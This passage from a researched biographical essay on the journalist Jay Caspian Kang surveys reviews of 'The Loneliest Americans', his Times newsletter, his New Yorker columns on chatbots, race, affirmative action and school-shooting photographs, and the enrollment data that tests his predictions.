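Kang talked to far fewer of the people he wanted politics to serve. Ho asked him why the book has no chapter about working-class Asians when he tells readers to put them first. He said this was the criticism he had worried about most while writing. He told her he hadn't left them out from laziness, since a month with delivery workers would have taken little more effort than his research on how developers built up Flushing, the immigrant neighborhood in Queens. He thought such a chapter belonged in a separate book that he hadn't figured out how to write, and that a study of the "hidden" Asian America without an organizing argument would be patronizing. He also said he was addressing people like himself, who already knew that poor Asians existed because they ordered food from them.

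Summer Kim Lee, who teaches English at UCLA, accepts something like this defense in *Learning in Being Lonely*, her 2021 review for Jewish Currents. She grants that Kang risks "further forgetting the forgotten" but thinks his focus on the elite is essential to a book about who gets to represent Asian Americans in public. Another critic, Madeline Leung Coleman, had faulted Kang for not speaking to any of the working poor. Lee responds by asking who could possibly be their perfect spokesperson.

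Kang makes a factual claim that the Asian American label has little to offer people outside the professional class. He could reasonably leave workers out if he only wanted to shame professionals, but the way to check this claim is to ask workers, and that doesn't require a perfect spokesperson. The Jewish Currents reviewer raises the same doubt. At New York's City Hall in November 2021, the reviewer saw taxi drivers who appeared to come from several parts of Asia on hunger strike over their debts, and wondered if they felt any specifically Asian American bond, but "didn't ask."

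### A political project or a label

Bhattacharya (2022) shares much of Kang's politics but wrote the most hostile of the long reviews, *The Loneliest Americans is an incoherent rejection of Asian American identity*. He had enjoyed the podcast for its directness about class. He agrees that liberal Asian politics is preoccupied with representation, and he praises the chapter on testing centers. But he thinks Kang mistakes his own circle for Asian America and ignores people who have been organizing the working class under that name for years.

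His main example is Grassroots Asians Rising, a national network of working-class groups. One member, CAAAV, supported Akai Gurley's family during Liang's trial while continuing to campaign for tenants in Chinatown. The network is good evidence that people on the right aren't the only ones organizing as Asian Americans, but weaker evidence against what Kang told Ho, that left-wing groups do valuable work without much national influence. Kang similarly conceded to Han that some people were already building an Asian America around those who suffer most, but said it wasn't yet mainstream.

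Bhattacharya also interviewed Janelle Wong, a senior researcher at the survey group AAPI Data, who agrees with Kang that most Asian Americans identify more with their national origin than with the broader label. But 21 percent said they identified more with the broader community after the pandemic, a change also prominent among first-generation immigrants and noncitizens. This is hard to reconcile with Kang's claim that nobody "really believes that Asian America actually exists". The change doesn't show that a political group has formed, because people can feel more Asian American without joining anything.

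Wong also found that Asian Americans of different national origins and income levels agree with one another on gun control, government health care and taxing the rich more than Americans in general do. This would make them easier to organize. Still, a Korean and an Indian who both want higher taxes on the rich can campaign together without calling themselves Asian American.

Cathy Dang, the network's national director, makes a better argument. She told Bhattacharya that institutions treat Asians as one group however they see themselves. "Whether we like it or not, we are racialized," she said. Someone who attacks a stranger over the coronavirus is unlikely to ask first whether she is Chinese. Shared danger can give people a reason to act together even if they have no common history, and Kang's argument about shallow roots doesn't address this. His best answer is that Asians don't share the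 danger equally. He told The Millions that most of the victims were working-class and many spoke little English, while his own life in the Berkeley Hills was "great".

But money doesn't entirely remove the danger. Although Bhattacharya, who is South Asian, grew up middle class, people called his family terrorists after the September 11 attacks. He also points out that Kang describes being bullied for being Asian while doubting that he is a person of color. Kang can fairly say that his experience differs from a Black classmate's, but that is a reason to distinguish kinds of racism. It hardly supports his claim that the post-1965 immigrants "had no experience with American racism or oppression", and many of them experienced racism soon after they arrived.

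In Bhattacharya's account, Kang's alternative to the label "Asian American" is for Asians to organize as immigrants, alongside first-generation Latinos. Bhattacharya asks where this leaves Black Americans and Asians born in the United States, and whether a grocery owner and the cashier he underpays become allies because both are immigrants. Like "Asian American," the label "immigrant" can hide class differences.

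The Jewish Currents reviewer explains the gap between the 1960s radicals and later students differently. Public money had made college cheap or free, which left students room to protest. Governments then cut that funding during the same decades that the Asian population grew, and students in debt have good reasons to stick to engineering. This is a serious alternative to Kang's account because campus radicalism also faded among white students, which Hart-Celler can't explain.

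Lee and Bhattacharya disagree most sharply about Kang's habit of doubting himself. Kang describes sitting near Asian students at Berkeley, feeling comfortable around them and not understanding them at all. Lee considers this an honest account of watching people Kang is supposed to regard as his own. Bhattacharya finds such scenes disjointed and irrelevant, including one of a toddlers' ballet class full of white fathers and silent Asian mothers, and says a polemic ought to be "clarifying, inspiring, and focused". Lee is the better guide to the memoir. But if Kang persuaded a professional to commit class treason, that reader would finish the book without knowing whom to join, and could find out from Bhattacharya's review.

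Kang had told The Millions that he would rather critics panned the book than patted him on the head for speaking his truth. The reviews were mostly favorable. The Brooklyn Rail (2021) praised his "palpable restlessness", and Publishers Weekly called the book a "searing treatise". According to his publisher, Time, NPR and Mother Jones were among the outlets that named it one of the year's best.

### The Opinion newsletter

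Two months before the book came out, Kang began writing a New York Times newsletter every Monday and Thursday. MediaPost's *'NYT' Offers New Subscriber-Only Newsletters, Charges For Some Existing Ones* described its subject as "thorny questions in politics, culture and the economy". From August 16, 2021, the Times reserved at least 18 newsletters for paying subscribers, according to Axios' *NYT doubles down on subscription newsletters* (2021). Seven of them, including Kang's, were new ones from the Opinion section. The other writers included the technology journalist Kara Swisher, the sociologist Tressie McMillan Cottom and, as Nieman Lab (2021) reported, the linguist John McWhorter and the Anglican priest Tish Harrison Warren.

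In the first week he proposed taking over hotels to ease the housing crisis. He later wrote about NFTs (digital certificates of ownership then selling for large sums), Californians who wanted more housing built, and Chinese immigrants in the Mississippi Delta. He told Han that he felt "done writing about Asian America" and was now interested in how well-meaning people were dealing with homelessness in California.

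Some columns were much lighter. Kang still liked to begin with himself, but in "Touch Screens in Cars Solve a Problem We Didn't Have" he didn't have to speak for anyone else. He introduced himself there as a mostly sedentary 42-year-old who felt "perpetually assaulted by small changes in my daily routine". In another column, he recommended a charity that supports debate leagues in city schools, because debate had been the first thing to hold his attention as a "moody and listless adolescent".

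"If a Company Responds to Social Pressure, That's Progress" is closer to the concerns of the book. Kang begins with the previous week's newsletter, a conversation with the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò about "elite capture", the process by which the best-placed members of a group take over a movement for their own ends. They had discussed what happens to dissent when almost every message, however revolutionary at first, gets "processed and then ultimately defanged". The column's headline presents a company's response as progress, since it shows that pressure can move the company and people can apply more. A pessimist could conclude instead that protesters gain nothing when a corporation adopts their language, and may even lose, because the company looks better and the anger fades.

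But some responses cost a company almost nothing. After the Atlanta shootings, as Bhattacharya recalls, Amazon encouraged customers to buy from Asian-owned businesses. This did little for the people stacking shelves in those businesses and nothing obvious for women who worked in spas. A film studio that casts more Asian actors is also responding to social pressure, and in the book Kang had little patience for that sort of victory. The two positions are compatible if corporate concessions count as progress only for the people who receive them. Each time a company gives in, an activist would then have to ask whether any of the gain reaches the poor.

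Kang published his last Times newsletter on September 1, 2022. In his farewell, he said the decision to leave was his own and that readers' emails had made this "the most enjoyable and satisfying writing gig of my career". He was joining The New Yorker as a staff writer, a job he had been very angry about not getting in 2017. The Fine Print's *The Shrinking Roster of New York Times Subscriber-Only Newsletters* reported that by that October four of the seven new Opinion writers had stopped writing their newsletters regularly, and that some people working on the project complained that the Times told them little about what effect the project was having.

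## The New Yorker, 2022 to 2026

Kang became a staff writer at The New Yorker in September 2022. Agility PR's *North America (Archive September 19)* (2022), a list of media appointments dated September 20, includes his name, and his first column ran on October 4. On Twitter he told people to read him every Tuesday and Friday morning, the same pace he had kept at the Times. The magazine's spokesperson, Natalie Raabe, was less definite. She told The Fine Print that he would also write longer essays and features, "so we'll be experimenting with the cadence of the column to start."

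When Kang later returned to Longform, he was writing a weekly column and said he liked it "a lot better than the magazine writing". He had once spent a year and a half on the article about Michael Deng. A columnist eventually has to "kick it out the door", he said, and readers understand that the piece isn't supposed to be complete. The staff job was therefore mostly the kind of work he had just been doing in his newsletter.

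### Two columns about chatbots

In early December 2022, less than two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Kang asked in The New Yorker whether it could improve his novel. *Could an A.I. Chatbot Rewrite My Novel?* (2022) opens about twenty years earlier, when he had no interest in plot but knew he needed one for any literary success. He had begun to wonder whether he should be writing his own stories at all. He and his graduate school friends were obsessed with the Postmodernism Generator, a website by the programmer Andrew Bulhak that produces fake critical theory papers, which were funny because they were nonsense.

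ChatGPT wrote coherent sentences and could attempt a plot on request. Kang could have used help with plotting, since hardly any reviewer had defended the plot of *The Dead Do Not Improve*.

In the spring of 2023 he took up the broader question of why people should read human writing. Both columns react to the chatbots of that winter and spring, and they are a poor guide to what later models can do with a novel. The second question has aged better because it doesn't depend on how well a machine writes. Kang's own work suggests one answer. His poker essay is gripping partly because readers believe he really lost $9,000 to a pair of kings, whereas a chatbot could write the same scene, perhaps more elegantly, without having lost any money.

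### The Pulitzer nomination

On May 6, 2024, the Pulitzer Prizes named Kang a finalist for commentary, according to Bowdoin News' *Jay Caspian Kang '02 Named Pulitzer Finalist* (2024). The citation, in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, praises "original columns that force us to reexamine popular narratives" and mentions affirmative action, racial politics and the portrayal of gun violence. Vladimir Kara-Murza won for columns he wrote for The Washington Post from a prison cell in Russia. Brian Lyman of the Alabama Reflector was the other finalist.

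All five of Kang's nominated columns appeared in 2023, and two of them discuss books about race and economic power. *The Racial Politics of the N.B.A. Have Always Been Ugly*, which Bunk dates to March 21, is about Theresa Runstedtler's *Black Ball*, a history of Black basketball players in the 1970s. Spencer Haywood, Oscar Robertson and others went to court for more control over where they worked, and the mostly white press called players like them greedy. Runstedtler traces the public image of players as spoiled and undisciplined to this fight between Black labor and white owners. Kang agrees, and adds that basketball reporters still think like management, calling a contract good when it saves the team money and seldom asking why the league caps salaries where it does.

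A month later, in *Has Black Lives Matter Changed the World?*, he discussed *After Black Lives Matter* by Cedric Johnson, a socialist political scientist. Johnson argues that the police mainly control poor people, whatever their race, and that corporations embraced the movement because it didn't threaten them. Kang, who had watched a Black organizer reprimand a white protester for talking to a reporter, was sympathetic. "I do not think people stay allies for very long," he writes, whereas they act in their own interests for a lifetime. But he admits he can't reconcile this view with the fact that millions of people had marched behind a slogan about Black lives, while no broader critique of capitalism had moved them in the same way. The class politics he had urged in *The Loneliest Americans* faces the same problem.

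The column of April 25 is about Tucker Carlson, who had left Fox News the day before. Kang argues that liberals had greatly exaggerated the importance of one host. Carlson averaged more than three million viewers a night, but Kang credits the channel's loyal audience and points out that Megyn Kelly and Bill O'Reilly both became less prominent after leaving. "The network is the real star," he concludes. Carlson's later career does not fit this theory well. In February 2024, he interviewed Vladimir Putin in Moscow for his own show.

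### Affirmative action

In June 2023, the Supreme Court decided a lawsuit that Kang had covered for five years, including in his 2019 article for The New York Times Magazine. The plaintiff, Students for Fair Admissions, accused Harvard of discriminating against Asian American applicants. The Court ruled for the plaintiff and effectively ended affirmative action in college admissions. Kang's June 30 column, which the Pulitzer Prizes reproduce in full, sharply criticizes both Harvard and its defenders.

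Kang complains that defenders of affirmative action almost never tried to disprove the charge of discrimination and instead changed the subject, often to the preference colleges give to children of alumni. He finds the evidence "overwhelming", especially on Harvard's "personal rating" of applicants. In his view, the admissions office had relied on a stereotype of Asians as hardworking grinds with little personality. He notes in parentheses that Harvard has consistently denied this. He should have given the denial more space, because the federal judge who tried the case had ruled in 2019 that Harvard did not intentionally discriminate.

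Kang's main argument is that Regents of the University of California v. Bakke (1978) took away affirmative action's moral force and doomed it. In that case, Justice Lewis Powell wrote that a college could not use racial quotas to repair the harm done by slavery and later injustice. It could consider race only to create a "diverse" student body, which would benefit the college and its students.

Kang finds it easy to defend giving a poor Black student descended from slaves an advantage over a rich kid from a suburban private school. But a college that only wants diversity has no particular reason to look for that student. His own reporting and an article in The Harvard Crimson indicated that descendants of slaves were underrepresented among Harvard's Black students compared with the children of upwardly mobile Black immigrants.

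Many of Harvard's students were also very rich. Kang cites a 2017 study in which 4.5 percent of them came from the poorest fifth of the country's earners, and 15 percent from families making more than $630,000 a year. He calls the result "a counting game for rich kids". He says Harvard could have admitted far more students, taken hundreds of transfers from community colleges, or spent a fraction of its $53 billion endowment on free preparatory academies. He thinks it pursued diversity instead because diversity allowed it to stay exclusive.

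This argument is more persuasive about Harvard than about Powell. The justices were divided, Powell cast the deciding vote, and diversity was the justification he would accept, so a college that wanted to keep considering race after 1978 had to use it. But *Bakke* did not require Harvard to admit so many children of rich parents.

Kang also examined how the dissents treated Asian Americans. He found the word "Asian" three times in Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's 29-page dissent, once in a footnote, and no mention of the Chinese Exclusion Act or the internment of Japanese Americans. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that race-conscious admissions let Asian American applicants explain the value of their backgrounds. Kang read this as telling teenagers to "dance for acceptance" and to show why a Vietnamese applicant would add more to Harvard than another Chinese one. He writes that if the country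 is going to make decisions with its history in mind, it shouldn't lump a group it once expelled together with the people who expelled it.

That argument is strange coming from Kang, who doubted in *The Loneliest Americans* that the children of recent immigrants could claim exclusion and internment as their own history. Many of Harvard's Asian American applicants come from such families. If the daughter of Nigerian doctors can't stand in for the descendants of slaves, the son of Korean engineers can't easily stand in for Chinese laborers of the 1880s. Kang could reply that he is only holding Jackson to her own standard. He could also make the better argument that discrimination by Harvard would be wrong whatever happened in the 1880s.

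### What happened to Asian enrollment

Kang predicted that elite colleges would use essays and teacher recommendations to preserve most of their racial diversity, with even less transparency than before. He thought this and the elimination of standardized tests would "probably have the effect of capping the number of Asian students admitted".

Asian Americans made up 37 percent of Harvard's Class of 2028, the first admitted after the affirmative action ruling, and then 41 percent and 43.2 percent of the next two classes, according to Muir (2026), in *Black Enrollment Falls for Third Straight Year, Asian Enrollment Rises*. The latest figure, also in Harvard FAS's *Harvard College sees 55,104 applicants for Class of 2030* (2026), excludes the 9 percent of students who did not report their race. Harvard has counted this way only since the Class of 2028. That undermines the 11-point jump reported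 by Samson, in *Harvard’s Asian American enrollment surges in 2nd year after affirmative action ban*, which starts from 29.9 percent for the Class of 2027. But the three later classes are comparable, and Harvard would be unlikely to let the share rise six points in two years if it were capping Asian admissions.

One reason may be that Harvard required SAT or ACT scores again for the Class of 2029, after five admissions cycles without that requirement. The Asian American share of the class rose by four percentage points that year. Kang had expected colleges to keep dropping test requirements.

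Results at other universities were more mixed. NextShark's *Asian Americans grapple with mixed outcomes post-affirmative action* reports that Yale's Asian enrollment at first fell by 20 percent, and that the Asian American Coalition for Education filed a federal complaint accusing the university of using "racial proxies". Kang had predicted something very close to this. For the Class of 2030, though, Yale's Asian American share rose from the previous year while every other group's fell by a point or two, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *By the numbers*. At Johns Hopkins, the Asian American share fell slightly in 2026, but Wolfe (2026) notes in *Black and Hispanic enrollment continues to fall at Johns Hopkins University* that Asian Americans were still the largest group by far.

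The broader surveys are also evidence against a general cap. Bloomberg's *College Racial Diversity Drops Again as Trump Ramps Up Scrutiny* (2026) covers 27 elite schools, more than half of which reported equal or higher Asian enrollment. VerBruggen's *The Students for Fair Admissions Fallout* (2026) analyzes federal data for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. According to Samson's summary of the results in *Asian American enrollment up at elite colleges after affirmative action ruling*, the Asian American share rose in the first year at the most selective colleges as a group, but the changes varied widely between colleges.

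Kang was also wrong to expect that most colleges would maintain their racial diversity, at least if he meant near previous levels. All but two schools in the Bloomberg survey had a smaller share of Black freshmen in fall 2025 than in fall 2023, and 21 had a smaller share of Hispanic freshmen. Harvard's share of Black freshmen fell from 14 percent to 9.3 percent over the three classes, although Princeton's recovered from 5 percent to 8.4 percent in 2026.

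*College Enrollment Patterns After SFFA v. Harvard* (2026) links the test records of more than 12 million students to the colleges they entered. High-achieving students from underrepresented minorities were up to 10 percentage points less likely to enroll at highly selective colleges in fall 2024. If admissions offices were using essays to keep the makeup of their classes unchanged, they had limited success.

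His complaints about secrecy and money have held up better. Muir reports that Harvard's new way of counting made it hard to tell how its classes were changing. In February 2026 the Trump administration sued the university for refusing to hand over individual applicants' records, which could help show whether Harvard treats similar applicants differently because of race. Enrollment totals can't show that. Harvard had also made its financial aid more generous, yet with the Class of 2030 the share of freshmen receiving full tuition fell from 45 percent to 39 percent, and the share who were the first in their families to attend college fell from 20 percent to 17 percent. Kang had wanted Harvard to admit many more students, but it admitted roughly 3.7 percent of that year's applicants.

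### Photographs of children killed in shootings

In the last of the nominated columns, from November 28, 2023, Kang argues that the public should see photographs of children killed in school shootings if their parents agree. He wrote it several weeks into the war in Gaza, when pictures of dead children were all over social media, but Americans had almost never seen such pictures of American children. After a school shooting they see surveillance footage, smiling school portraits and a police chief at a press conference, in an order so familiar that Kang compares it to a television show. He cites Mamie Till as a precedent for showing more. She insisted on an open casket for her murdered son, Emmett, so that the world would see what his killers had done.

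The Washington Post had just published a long report on shootings with the AR-15 rifle. It showed the blood-streaked floor of a classroom in Uvalde, Texas, and white body bags in a school hallway, but very few bodies. Some families had been willing to let the paper show their dead relatives. The editor, Sally Buzbee, said the potential harm to victims' families outweighed the journalistic value of showing recognizable bodies. Kang calls this decision "perfectly acceptable", then asks why the Post would protect families from something they had agreed to.

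He takes the objections seriously. Parents who consented would face excruciating public exposure, the photograph might traumatize other victims' families again, and a dead child can no longer ask for privacy. He also isn't sure that the body bags were enough, even though anyone's child could be inside. He answers the charge that such pictures are propaganda by saying it is "far more manipulative to edit out the dead children". He expects the pictures to come out anyway, probably on social media and possibly from a shooter. Editors would then have to decide whether to print a cleaner version of what everyone had already seen.

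Kang's question about consent is a good reply to the worry about the parents who say yes, but it doesn't address the worry about the other parents. Buzbee was presumably thinking of them too, and one couple can't consent on behalf of the parents of a classmate who died in the same room.

He is also surprisingly confident that the pictures would have an effect. In the Carlson column, seven months earlier, he had said he was "always" skeptical when the media claimed to drive events, because the idea flatters them. Now he was relying on such a claim. His evidence was the world's response to the images from Gaza, which had horrified people but had not ended the war. The case for letting parents choose is stronger, because they could have the right to show what happened to their child even if no law changed afterward.

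### "American Son"

Kang also directed *American Son*, an ESPN *30 for 30* documentary about the tennis player Michael Chang. It follows Chang's run at the 1989 French Open, which coincided with the massacre of protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing. Kang's first post for FreeDarko was also about an Asian American athlete, Jeremy Lin.

The film was released in 2024, though the biography published by the Pulitzer Prizes and Bowdoin News both say it premiered in 2023. ESPN had planned to show it at the Tribeca Festival in 2023, but that May, Kang wrote on Twitter that the network had pulled it and postponed it to July 2024. The earlier date probably comes from the canceled premiere.
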